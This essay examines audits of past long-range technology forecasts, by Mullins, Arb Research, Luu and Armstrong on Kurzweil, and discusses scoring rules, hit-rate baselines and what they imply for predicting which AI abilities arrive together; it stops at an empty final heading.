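# What scored records of past technology forecasts imply for predicting which AI abilities arrive together

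## What a scored forecast is and what an AI capability profile is

A long-range forecast is a statement about something ten or more years ahead. In the twentieth century, the RAND Corporation, the Hudson Institute, NASA and the United Nations all published collections of long-range forecasts about technology, and newspapers printed many others by scientists and novelists. Many of these forecasts were about the year 2000, so researchers can now check them, and several have. An audit is a systematic scoring of a collection of old forecasts against what happened.

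Audits of past forecasts attract interest partly because people often respond to large claims about future artificial intelligence by asking how well earlier thinkers did at predicting decades ahead. Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, took that question seriously enough to commission an audit, which he discusses in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*.

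Audits of past forecasts usually report a hit rate, which is of limited use for AI. AI is a collection of abilities, such as proving theorems, writing software and handling objects, and planners need to know which of them will arrive at about the same time. Old forecasts can help with that only if the auditor records how they went wrong as well as how often.

### How an audit works

Mullins (2018) set out the procedure in unusual detail in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*. Mullins, an engineer at the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology, did the work for Open Philanthropy, which picked 17 documents for their analytical rigour and relevance to its own work. One was dropped because it turned out to quote other people's forecasts. The choice of documents matters a good deal, since an auditor who starts from famous successes will find a high success rate.

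Her team then extracted statements from the remaining 16. Each statement had to have a clear time frame of ten years or more, come from an identifiable method, and be worded specifically enough to check. They found 769 and set eight aside as unusable.

Most of the judgement in scoring a forecast goes into deciding what counts as fulfilled. Forecasters write loosely, so Mullins gave vague words fixed meanings, such as four to ten for "several" and within five years for "soon". "Will", "should", "likely" and "probably" were all read as a definite yes, so a forecast hedged with "probably" was treated the same as a certain one. Statements with "may" or "could" did not count as forecasts.

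Mullins also needed a rule for dates. She allowed an error on either side of 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. She could have chosen a different percentage, and a wider window makes success easier. On her assumptions, an uninformed guess would succeed 21% of the time with an allowance of 30%, 33% of the time with 50%, and 60% of the time with 100%.

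She also distinguished between a technology existing and being widely adopted. Someone had built a flying car by 2010, so a forecast that flying cars would exist by then came true, but a forecast that they would be commonplace did not.

The researchers waited until then to look up what had happened, usually in at least two independent sources, and a senior analyst checked the result. They were able to settle 435 forecasts. About 41% of those needed at least moderate interpretation, so even a careful audit contains a lot of opinion.

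Mullins's team split compound forecasts before scoring them. For example, a forecast that there will be more error messages and that they will be more helpful became two entries. The team also excluded forecasts of the form "because of X, Y will happen". These rules make counting possible, but they discard whatever the forecaster believed about which things would come together.

Other auditors split texts into forecasts and score them differently. Arb Research, the group that audited Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein for Karnofsky, gave two points for clearly right, one for ambiguous or a near miss, and none for clearly wrong. Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, later had an AI model repeat part of that work on a newspaper article by Asimov. The model and Arb's human readers gave the same score to seven of the ten forecasts they had in common, even after Spicer had adjusted the instructions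 to bring the scores closer. Four of Arb's forecasts had no match in the model's list. Spicer guesses that the model had combined two of them, a space station and a return to the moon, with its other entries about space.

### Three kinds of error and one telephone

On 16 August 1964 the *New York Times* printed *Visit to the World's Fair of 2014*, Asimov's essay about life fifty years later (Asimov, 1964). He wrote that people would see as well as hear whoever they telephoned, and that the screen would also serve "for studying documents and photographs and reading passages from books". By 2014 anyone with a smartphone could do all of this. Karnofsky lists the sentence about the screen among Asimov's correct forecasts and says he would have found it impressive even in 2004.

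Whether "correct" is the right mark depends on what the marker is willing to forgive.

A forecast has a **timing error** when the event it predicts happens outside the forecast period. For example, one communications forecast in Mullins's collection, made in 1964 for 1984, came true in 2009. Asimov's telephone is harder to classify because its arrival has no single date. According to the BBC's *World's Fair* (2014), the first transcontinental video call took place on 20 April 1964, four months before his essay, and the fair itself had video telephone booths. If Asimov meant only that such a telephone would exist, the video half of his forecast was true before he made it, and Mullins's method would count it as fifty years early and a failure. Her team ran into the same problem with RAND's 1964 survey of experts, which contained a forecast that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type weapon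 by 1984. The bazooka dates from 1942, so the researchers assumed that they must be misreading the forecast.

In 1964 a three-minute video call between Washington and New York cost $16, about $118 in 2014 money. If Asimov meant that ordinary people would make video calls, his forecast gets the opposite score. Thirty per cent of fifty years is fifteen, so the window runs from 1999 to 2029, which includes Skype and FaceTime. Scientific American's *Asimov’s Predictions from 1964* (2014) credits him with predicting video calling. Elsewhere in the essay, it avoids this ambiguity by adding a category for things that were feasible by 2014 but not commonplace. Moving pavements are in that category because airports had them but city streets did not.

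A **configuration error** means that people achieved the function that was forecast, but through a different device, route or use. Asimov wrote of a telephone with a screen, but didn't say whether it would sit on a desk or in a pocket. He expected long-distance calls to travel by synchronous satellite. In 2014 a video call was usually made with a program on a computer or a pocket telephone, and the signal travelled over the internet, which Scientific American lists among the developments he did not foresee. Much of that traffic ran as laser light through glass fibre. Asimov had considered sending laser beams through plastic pipes on earth, but expected engineers still to be "playing with that problem in 2014". An auditor will accept these differences when scoring only the function, but not when treating the route as part of the forecast.

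A single forecast can also contain several errors. AT&T began selling the Picturephone, a video telephone for homes and offices, in 1970. According to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*, company officials forecast 100,000 subscribers by 1975 and a million by 1980. The service never came near those figures. Video calling reached many millions of people decades later than forecast, and on other devices. The officials were right that people would want video calls, but wrong about the date and the device.

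A **bundling error** occurs when things forecast to arrive together arrive far apart, or when things treated as separate arrive together. Asimov's passage has examples of both. After the screen, he predicted satellites that would let a caller dial any spot on earth, including the weather stations of Antarctica, and then calls to people in the moon colonies. By 2014 parts of Antarctica had a dialling code, as the BBC confirmed, and the moon had no colonists. Taken as one forecast about communications, the passage is half wrong. But the entry that Karnofsky reproduces contains only the sentence about the screen, so the auditor cannot count the moon colonies against it.

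The opposite mistake, treating developments as separate when they came together, is harder to spot because no single sentence is false. Asimov foresaw very small computers, but he put them in robots, as their "brains", and predicted telephones with screens in a different part of the essay. Small computers were later built into telephones, which is why telephone screens could show books. An auditor who scores the two forecasts separately can mark both correct and miss that Asimov did not connect them.

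### Capability profiles

In his essay, Asimov also roughly sketched what the machines of 2014 would be good at. Computers were already translating Russian into English at the 1964 fair, and he expected much more of them. He thought robots would be "neither common nor very good", with a large, slow housemaid as a showpiece, yet he also expected machines to do nearly every routine job better than any human. He was predicting different levels for different abilities at one date. The modern version of such a list is a capability profile, which gives the level that an AI system, or the best AI of a given date, reaches on each of several distinct abilities.

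The figures below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 100, and show only what a profile looks like.

| Ability | Year 0 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Solving mathematics problems | 30 | 90 |
| Writing software | 25 | 85 |
| Answering factual questions without guessing | 50 | 65 |
| Tidying a room with a robot body | 15 | 20 |
| *Average* | *30* | *65* |

The average rises from 30 to 65. It would also be 65 if every ability had gone to 65, but that would be a very different AI, one that was mediocre at both mathematics and clearing up a kitchen. A forecaster who predicted the average perfectly could still be wrong about what people would use AI for in Year 5.

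Real profiles are harder to draw up than this one. A score of 90 in mathematics and a score of 20 in tidying come from different tests, so a point on one may not be worth a point on the other. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, argue that benchmarks, the field's standard tests, have guided progress but done little to explain it, and they propose general scales as a remedy. The phrase "the best AI of a given date" can also mislead, because the best system at mathematics and the best at tidying may be different systems. In that case, the profile describes the state of the art, but no single system has that profile.

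### Marginal and joint forecasts

Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 50% chance of reaching 90 in mathematics by a certain year, and a 50% chance of reaching 90 in tidying by the same year. Each is a marginal forecast, a probability for one event taken alone. A joint forecast gives a probability for every combination: both abilities, only mathematics, only tidying, or neither. Quite different joint forecasts can fit the same pair of marginals.

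| View of the two abilities | Both | Only mathematics | Only tidying | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They arrive together or not at all | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| They have nothing to do with each other | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Progress on one crowds out the other | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

In every row, mathematics and tidying each have a 50% chance. The chance of getting both ranges from 0% to 50%, and the marginals give no reason to prefer any figure in between. Marginals closer to 0% or 100% narrow the range. For events with probabilities *a* and *b*, the chance of both is at least *a* + *b* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of the two. With 90% and 80%, the chance of both must lie between 70% and 80%. But long-range forecasters seldom have grounds for being that sure, and marginals near 50% provide almost no information about which abilities will arrive together.

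The number of combinations also grows quickly, from 16 for four abilities to 1,024 for ten. Even with a probability for every combination, "both by 2040" could mean that one ability arrives in 2028 and the other in 2039, so a forecaster who cares about the gap between them has to give joint probabilities for several dates.

### The Brier score

According to *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023), researchers who ask forecasters for probabilities usually measure accuracy with a proper scoring rule, such as the one Brier published in 1950. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

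If a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance and it doesn't happen, the score is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. If it does happen, the score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. Lower scores are better. One hit and one miss at 90% average 0.41, which is much worse than the 0.25 a forecaster gets by always saying 50%.

A score is "proper" if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* and states *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which equals (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest, at zero, when *q* equals *p*.

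Asimov gave no probabilities, and Spicer considers the Brier score inappropriate for statements like his. An auditor could assign a probability, say 90% for "will", but the score would then depend on the auditor's judgment. The telephone prediction would score 0.01 if the auditor overlooked the satellite detail and 0.81 otherwise. Even when forecasters give their own probabilities, an average score over separate events doesn't measure how well they predicted which abilities would arrive together. A forecaster who gives each of two abilities a 50% chance scores 0.25 whether they arrive together, separately or not at all.

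The lesson for AI forecasting depends on which kind of error was most common in the old forecasts. If it was timing, a forecaster can keep the list of abilities and spread out the dates. If it was configuration, the forecaster should predict functions and leave the device open. If it was bundling, forecasting each ability carefully on its own would not prevent the error, and a capability profile is by definition a bundle. Any of these lessons may not carry over to AI, because the old forecasts covered technologies such as rockets, telephones and power stations. One AI system can acquire several abilities from the same training, a link that videophones and moon colonies never had.

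## Two readings of the futurists' record: tolerable or poor

People who have scored old forecasts disagree widely about how many were wrong. In 2022 Karnofsky looked at the scores of three science fiction writers' forecasts and concluded that futurists had done "fine". Later that year Dan Luu, a programmer, scored a different group, futurists from a Wikipedia list, and found that none got more than one forecast in ten right. Spicer, who uses the same scoring scheme as Karnofsky's auditors, refers readers to Luu for the opposing view.

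Both men discuss the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts have earned marks from 94% down to 7%.

### The marks for Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Karnofsky wanted forecasters who had written about things somewhat like AI, had given them reasonable thought, and weren't famous for having been right. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein after half remembering the phrase "Big Three" of science fiction and looking it up. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research then gathered 475 files of the three men's books, essays and interviews, about a third of their nonfiction. They left out the novels and stories, so the audit covers only nonfiction, which none of the three was famous for.

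Arb's team found the forecasts partly with pattern-matching software and partly by reading, and hired contractors to help with the scoring. They marked each forecast for correctness and rated its difficulty from 1 to 5. A 1 meant the forecast was already common knowledge, a 3 that it was speculative but on trend, and a 5 that the writer had no trend to go on. They also noted whether it was purely about what technology could do or about how technology would affect the economy or culture. They dropped forecasts unrelated to technology.

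Most of the forecasts had no date. Arb usually assigned these the average horizon of the same writer's dated forecasts, which is reasonable but makes the audit a weak test of timing.

Karnofsky reports the results for forecasts at least thirty years ahead. The figures below leave out the ambiguous cases and near misses.

| | All forecasts | Technology only | Difficulty 4 or 5 | Difficult, technological and dated |
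|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 21 (48%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | 6 of 11 (55%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 1 of 17 (6%) | 0 of 1 |

Subtracting the second column from the first leaves the forecasts about the economy and culture. Together, the three men were right roughly 51% of the time about what technology could do and roughly 35% of the time about its effects. This may be somewhat encouraging for people forecasting AI abilities, since a forecast about an ability is closer to a forecast about what technology can do.

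Surprisingly, Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on the forecasts rated hard than on their forecasts overall. The numbers are small, so this may be luck. A grader in 2022 may also have found it difficult to tell which ideas had seemed far-fetched in 1960, or may have given high difficulty ratings to forecasts that had come true in striking detail.

Arb offered critics five dollars for each spreadsheet cell they got it to change, and readers took up the offer. In 1949 Heinlein predicted that space travel would come in much less than fifty years, and Arb marked this wrong. One reader protested that Sputnik flew only eight years later. The data collector replied that Heinlein meant mass travel, because the passage is about a frail aunt who has retired to the moon. Heinlein also forecast that a giant radar net with an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Arb marked this correct,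 apparently because autopilots exist. The same reader objected that it was plainly wrong, and Arb changed the mark to ambiguous.

They also argued over Heinlein's forecast that interplanetary travel was waiting at the front door "C.O.D.", or cash on delivery. The data collector took this to mean that space travel would be an ordinary consumer purchase. The reader took it to mean that the technology was ready for anyone willing to pay the enormous cost, so a government programme would count. Both readings are plausible, but the forecast is wrong on the first and right on the second.

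### Why Karnofsky calls the record fine

Karnofsky admits that he has no benchmark for "fine". He can't say how well random guessing would have scored, because nobody knows what list of possible futures to guess from. Instead, he reads the forecasts and judges how obvious they were. Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though people would be working on a manned expedition. Karnofsky finds that impressive, and thinks that getting about half of such detailed claims right is a good result. Clarke's correct forecasts impress him less, because many amount to predicting that progress won't be too exciting. He calls Heinlein "unserious and inaccurate".

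Karnofsky then separates accuracy from confidence. A 2002 audit found that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's book *The Year 2000* was right about 45% of the time. Karnofsky's colleague Luke Muehlhauser doubts how much such audits can show, but he judged the pair grossly overconfident because he read them as 90–95% sure of their forecasts. Karnofsky sees a common pattern in which people get 40–50% of their interesting forecasts right but look foolish because they present them as near certainties. Readers can still use such forecasts if they treat them as less certain than the forecasters claimed.

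Karnofsky then applies the argument to AI. The novelists guessed casually, with little reasoning and no probabilities. People who forecast the arrival of transformative AI have surveyed hundreds of researchers, spent thousands of hours on reports and practised stating their uncertainty. Karnofsky expects this to make their forecasts better. But he thinks that even forecasts only as good as Asimov's would be reason enough to take seriously the idea that AI could make this the most important century in history.

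This conclusion is modest, and low scores would barely weaken it. A one-in-three chance of an important enough event is ample reason to prepare. The comparisons are weaker. One reader suspected selection bias, since science fiction whose imagined future looks ridiculous today is less likely to become a classic. Another guessed that the elaborate AI reports would do somewhat worse than the novelists, because people who write for institutions try to look respectable as well as to be right. Leech replied that the novelists were biased too, towards being entertaining.

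### Luu's stricter marks

Luu wanted to learn which forecasting methods work so that he could judge people who now make claims about the next ten to fifty years. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid picking his own examples, then left some of them out. Stephen Hawking's forecasts were mostly too far in the future to score, and Luu could easily find only some song lyrics by the musician Laurie Anderson, which people had linked to the September 11 attacks.

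Every futurist he could score did badly. He then added some people he remembered as having good records, and he acknowledges that choosing them from memory could bias the comparison.

| Forecaster | Luu's mark | What he marked |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor | 7% | 59 forecasts from Wikipedia's list |
| Michio Kaku, physicist | 3% | About half of a 1997 book |
| Patrick Dixon, business writer | 10% | A 1998 book |
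| Gerard O'Neill, physicist | About 0% | The few forecasts already due |
| Steve Yegge, programmer | 50% | Nine forecasts from 2004 |
| Bryan Caplan, economist | 100% | 23 bets, by Caplan's own count |

Alvin Toffler and John Naisbitt were too vague to score. Luu did think Naisbitt's general picture of the future was better than most.

Luu thinks the poor forecasters failed because they applied one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth or the importance of quantum physics, to subjects they knew only from conversation. Kaku expected the microprocessor to be obsolete by 2020 and fibre optics to survive, which Luu traces to Kaku's view that only fibre optics depended on quantum effects. Dixon saw that telephone lines were getting cheaper and concluded that homes would have a great many of them by 2005, though he also expected mobile phones to spread fast. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life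 expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within a decade. Luu puts the American gain at the time at about 0.2 years per year.

The forecasters with good records knew their subjects in detail and reviewed their mistakes. Yegge thought readers had scored him too generously. Luu also praises internal memos by Bill Gates and Nathan Myhrvold of Microsoft, who saw in the 1990s that the web browser could become a more important platform than any operating system. He does not score the memos because they have no dates.

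Luu may well be right about expertise, but his sample can't establish it. Yegge mostly looked only five to ten years ahead. Caplan bets against other people's rash claims, so his perfect record includes few large changes that he predicted. The people with good records were more cautious than the futurists or looked less far ahead, and either difference could produce much of the gap in accuracy even if expertise had no effect. Luu replies that the futurists' shorter-range forecasts were nowhere near 50% accurate either. He also offers a counterexample to his own explanation. Steve Ballmer ran Microsoft with information as good as Gates had had, and said the iPhone had no chance of winning significant market share.

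### What Luu holds against Arb and Karnofsky

In an appendix to his audit, Luu reviews the opposing evidence and accuses Karnofsky of repeatedly rounding up. His simplest complaint is that Karnofsky divides the right answers by the right plus the wrong, which leaves out near misses that Luu thinks should count as wrong. Arb's figures put near misses and ambiguous cases in one category. Counting that whole category as wrong would lower Asimov's score from 44% to 35%, Clarke's from 47% to 40% and Heinlein's from 32% to 28%. Those are the largest reductions this complaint could justify, and Luu accepts that the three would still score well above the futurists in his audit.

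He also thinks that Arb gave full marks to sentences that forecast nothing. In one, Asimov only asks questions, such as whether computers would make sport so predictable that the public lost interest. Another is that computers "may well" foster human creativity, which would be true whatever happened. A third is that pollution will become more apparent and people will try harder to deal with it. If many of the hits are like this, the hit rate is weak evidence of foresight. Luu gives examples but no count, so it is hard to know how far the marks would fall without them, but this seems a more serious objection than the one about near misses.

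Arb's researchers noted that the novelists hardly ever named a year, a technology and a measurable level, whereas Karnofsky's forecasts about AI have dates and probabilities. A 45% success rate on loose statements doesn't suggest 45% on precise ones, because loose statements have more ways to come true.

Luu also doubts that modern methods are better. He points to a report on AI timelines that Karnofsky relied on, whose result depends heavily on how much cheaper computing will become. By Luu's account, the report's model puts the chance of transformative AI at 34% if hardware stops improving and 88% if computing is free and unlimited. That range comes from one number, which Luu says someone without deep knowledge of semiconductors made up. He thinks adding a probability to such an estimate only makes it look rigorous.

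Karnofsky can accept much of this, since he only needs the forecasts to have some value. Luu asks whether anyone should rely on them, which is closer to what matters for a planner who needs to know which AI abilities will exist in a given year.

### Kurzweil, from 94% to 7%

Kurzweil believes that the power and price of information technology follow smooth exponential curves, and in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he used that idea to predict life in 2009, 2019 and later years. In early 2010, after a blogger listed seven forecasts for 2009 that seemed to have failed, Kurzweil replied that he had made 108. By his count, 89 were entirely correct and 13 were "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. John Rennie calculated in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010) that the two groups together made up 94.4% of the total.

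Later that year Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, found 147 forecasts for 2009 in the same book. He marked 115 as correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups make up the 86% that his admirers quote. This list had 39 more forecasts than the earlier one but only 25 more successes, so dividing the text more finely lowered his own score by eight points. He isn't unusual in marking himself kindly. In *more on technological forecasting accuracy*, another futurist reports scoring his own forecasts from the 1990s as 66% correct and 22% essentially correct.

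In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong split Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited nine outside volunteers, who gave 531 marks on a scale of true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false and false. They marked 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group, from the volunteering site Youtopia, was harsher, at 30% and 57%. Armstrong had told the volunteers to allow two extra years, to give no benefit of the doubt, and not to penalise a forecast for being trivial. He concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster and a very poor judge of his own record. Kurzweil's forecasts later became one of the five cases in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), a paper on how to assess claims about AI.

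In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, with 34 volunteers and 105 statements. This time only about 24% of the marks were true or weakly true, and about half were plainly false.

| Who marked | Statements | Year forecast | Counted as success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 108 | 2009 | Correct, or a few years late | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 | 2009 | Correct, or a few years late | 86% |
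| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | 2009 | True or weakly true by 2011 | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 | 2009 | True or weakly true by 2011 | 30% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 | 2019 | True or weakly true | 24% |
| Luu | 59 | Mostly 2019 | Every part true, on time | 7% |

Luu argues that even 24% is too high. Armstrong added up all the marks, but Luu thinks the marks for each statement should be averaged first, and then only 3 of the 105 statements for 2019 come out closest to "true". He calls the added-up totals meaningless because volunteers could skip statements. That seems too strong for 2019, since 24 of the 34 volunteers marked every statement, and Armstrong found that leaving out the four who had skipped around made no difference to the rounded results. Luu's own method is also odd, because an average comes out as "true" only if nearly all the volunteers agree. By the same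 test, only 32 statements are "false", and the other 70 are in between.

### Where the 79 points went

Kurzweil's 86% and Luu's 7% are 79 percentage points apart. Nobody has scored a single list of forecasts under all the different rules, so any breakdown of the gap by cause is rough, but the published figures set some limits.

Kurzweil's forecasts score 86% by his own count but 42% by Armstrong's first panel, for the same book and target year. Kurzweil counted 12 late forecasts as successes, which added eight points to his score. The real effect of dates must be smaller, since Armstrong also allowed two extra years. Armstrong also split the text into 25 more statements than Kurzweil did. If all the extra statements and the late forecasts had failed, Kurzweil would have 115 successes out of 172, or 67%. Dates and splitting together therefore explain at most about 19 of the 44 points. The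 remaining 25 or so come from differences in how people interpreted the wording.

Kurzweil forecast that three-dimensional chips would be in common use, and he marked that correct because makers of image sensors used them. Rennie answered in IEEE Spectrum that they were a niche product. Kurzweil also forecast eyeglass displays that project images into the eye. He marked this correct because some armed forces had them and the forecast "did not say that all displays would be this way". Luu marked it wrong because pilots already had head-mounted displays in 1999, so a few specialist users ten years later don't show that the forecast came true. Luu's argument seems better, because a forecast predicts no change if it is read in a way that made it true when it was written. Rennie makes the same point about Kurzweil's 2005 claim that computers would "disappear" by 2010, arguing that if smartphones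 count as disappearance, computers had already disappeared when Kurzweil made the claim.

The other 35 points are the gap between Armstrong's first panel and Luu. Luu marked a Wikipedia list that Kurzweil's business partner had cited, with roughly 40 entries about 2019 and only about 15 about 2009. Armstrong's volunteers gave 42% for 2009 and 24% for 2019, so they would have given about 29% on a list with that mixture. The choice of statements therefore accounts for about 13 points. Strictness about dates accounts for perhaps another ten. Luu notes that about half a dozen of the predictions marked as failures did come true later in some form, such as usable speech-to-text in about 2013, and accepting all of these would raise Luu's figure from 7% to 17%. That leaves about 12 points for strictness about wording.

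The choice and splitting of statements explain up to about 24 of the 79 points, leniency on dates explains up to about 18, and leniency about form and degree explains at least 37. A small independent check on the last figure comes from ten of Kurzweil's forecasts that Armstrong marked himself before he recruited anyone. He found five at least partly true. A reader then marked the same ten with almost the same deadline, but required every part of a forecast to hold, and passed only two.

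These categories overlap. Kurzweil counts telephone translation as a success because apps for it went on sale during 2009. Luu counts it as a failure because the translations were hopeless in 2010 and still often comical in 2022. They seem to disagree about quality, but if the apps become good enough for everyone, the prediction will count as a timing error.

Luu's rule for forecasts with several parts is more relevant to AI. Kurzweil forecast that people would use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu accepted the books but failed the forecast, because Kurzweil had written "and". An auditor who split it into four would have given it one out of four. Splitting scores each part separately, while Luu's rule treats the sentence as a claim that all the parts would arrive together. This difference accounts for some of the gap between the generous and severe scores.

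Splitting a prediction can also make its score too generous. Kurzweil predicted in the book that intelligent roads would be in use for long journeys and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first claim false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half marks despite being wrong about the only interesting part.

A hit rate can also be too harsh when many statements depend on one assumption, because it counts each statement as a separate test. The volunteers were unanimous on only five of the statements for 2019. They judged all five false, and all five were about virtual reality so convincing that people would use it for telephone calls, medical examinations and sex. Kurzweil made one large mistake about virtual reality, and the audit counted it at least five times. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* pointed out that anyone could issue a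 thousand forecasts of computer speed, one for each consecutive minute, and nearly all of them would succeed or fail together.

Another reader, who had scored some of Kurzweil's forecasts years earlier, thought Kurzweil had overestimated how much hardware and biology would change but had done much better on software. The overall percentage, whether 86 or 7, doesn't show this kind of difference between fields.

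### Marking by language model

Arb's audit took about eight person-weeks, so there is good reason to automate it. In *Who's track record of AI predictions would you like to see evaluated?* (January 2025), Spicer reported promising first results from automating parts of Arb's method and asked for suggestions about whose predictions to evaluate next.

The test used only two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, and the one article by Asimov. Extraction was less stable than scoring. GPT-4o found as few as 6 forecasts and as many as 17 in the same article, even with settings meant to make its answers repeatable. The more capable o1 found between 12 and 17. Spicer saw no meaningful difference in how the two models scored forecasts, and both tended to be harsher than Arb. The figure of seven identical scores out of ten comes from a single run that Spicer considered typical.

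With only ten forecasts, seven matches are consistent with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Spicer had tuned the instructions, apparently on the same article, so agreement might well be lower on a new text. He expected that showing the model more examples would raise agreement to about 90%.

Still, seven out of ten may be close to what two people would manage. On Armstrong's five-point scale, the volunteers' marks for a 2019 statement had an average standard deviation of 0.97, where perfect agreement would give 0 and marks spread evenly over the scale would give 1.4. Language models have improved a lot since o1, and a current one would probably extract forecasts more consistently. But somebody would still have to tell it whether a technology that a few armies use counts as "common", and Kurzweil and Luu would disagree about that.

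Spicer didn't try to automate the difficulty ratings, which he expected to be harder to automate, or the collection of documents, which had taken five of Arb's eight person-weeks. When forecasts are easy to score, it is also easier to single out people who are expected to score badly. One reader who answered Spicer's invitation said he could name a well-known critic of current AI, but would be doing so because he disagreed with the man and expected him to look bad. He asked Spicer to pick people more or less at random.

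## The view that old forecasts can teach little

Karnofsky and Luu disagree about how good the old forecasts were, but both think scoring them is useful. Karnofsky's colleague Luke Muehlhauser came to doubt this. He wanted to know how far Open Philanthropy could rely on long-range forecasts, so he read the existing audits and then commissioned the one by Mullins. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he reports that he learned little from any of them and gives seven reasons.

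### Seven obstacles

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, forecasters expected "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases" to be available by 2000. Muehlhauser can't tell whether they meant one universal vaccine, a single vaccine against several diseases, or vaccines against the common diseases for most people. The forecast was wrong if it meant a universal vaccine, but if it meant a vaccine against several diseases, doctors already had one in 1964, against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. A 1980 forecast that the world's population would be 6.35 billion in 2000 is easier to score. The true figure was a little over 6.1 billion, so an auditor only has to decide whether 3 or 4% too high is close enough.

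Another forecast from 1964 was that by 2000 automation would have advanced from menial robot services to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine would count if it did well only on IQ tests, or if it beat people at chess. The forecasters had described machine intelligence as a single level, but machines turned out to be very good at some things and hopeless at others.

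Other forecasts are precise, but nobody has reliable figures to check them against. In 1967 someone forecast that about 232 million Americans would be aged 14 or over in 2000. Mullins's team found two sources for the true number, but they disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. Government agencies can also stop measuring the quantity a forecast is about before the forecast falls due.

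Few of the forecasters gave probabilities, so auditors have to guess how confident they were, as Muehlhauser did with Kahn and Wiener. Words like "likely" don't help much, because people use them for very different probabilities. In one example from Open Philanthropy's notes to the article, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy in 1961 that the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one against.

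Auditors also usually lack a baseline, the score a simple method would have got on the same questions. Without one, they can't tell how hard the forecasts were.

The forecasters had little incentive to be accurate. As far as Muehlhauser could find, nobody involved in even the best-known long-range studies later checked their forecasts. Very few studies had several people or methods compete on the same questions.

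Even when one group of forecasters clearly did better, an auditor can rarely say why. Luu's forecasters, for example, differed in method, subject, period and caution all at once. To find out which method works, researchers would need to assign forecasters to methods at random or isolate the effect of method in some other way.

The last obstacle is that old forecasts may not be relevant to new ones. Muehlhauser's colleagues have had hours of training in giving probabilities, and many know that it helps to start from a base rate, the frequency with which similar things have happened before. This should make them better than most past forecasters. But they write their forecasts quickly and often vaguely, and some are about things that have never happened. Muehlhauser doesn't claim to know the net effect of these differences.

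### Why a hit rate needs a baseline

The missing baseline most undermines the percentages that Arb, Armstrong and Luu calculated. Suppose that a fraction *e* of a forecaster's statements are so easy that anyone would get them right, and that the forecaster gets a fraction *s* of the others right. The hit rate is then *e* + (1 − *e*)*s*. An auditor observes only this total, and many combinations of *e* and *s* could have produced Kahn and Wiener's 45%.

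| Easy statements | Success on the others | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45% | 45% |
| 25% | 27% | 45% |
| 45% | 0% | 45% |

The forecaster in the top row has considerable foresight and the one in the bottom row has none.

Muehlhauser suggests two baselines for judging old forecasts: a poll of educated people taken when the forecasters were writing, or a straight line through the existing trend. Hardly anyone took such polls, and most technologies have no data to draw a line through. A third option is random guessing, which would get a question with three possible answers right a third of the time. But Karnofsky admitted that Asimov's forecasts have no such list of answers. Mullins did estimate a success rate for guessing, but Muehlhauser doesn't find her estimate convincing.

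### Technologies that nobody forecast

A hit rate also leaves out whatever the forecasters failed to mention. *The future is not what it used to be* (Kay, 1998) reviews the Hudson Institute's 1967 forecasts. The forecasters expected magnetohydrodynamic power generation, fuel-cell vehicles and a large expansion of nuclear power, and an auditor can score each of these. They did not anticipate miniaturisation, or that people would own personal computers instead of using terminals connected to a central machine, and these omissions may have been their worst mistakes.

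An auditor can count omissions only by starting from a list of what happened. Suppose 45 of 100 forecasts came true, and a historian who hasn't seen them lists the 50 most important new technologies of the period. If only 15 of those 50 appear among the forecasts, the forecasters had a hit rate of 45% but foresaw only 30% of the important technologies. Sticking to safe forecasts could have raised their hit rate, but they would probably have foreseen fewer of the important technologies. The historian's list would depend on hindsight and taste, which may be why audits start from the forecasts. But for anyone forecasting a set of AI abilities, omitting an important one could be worse than getting its date wrong.

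### A test over twenty-five years

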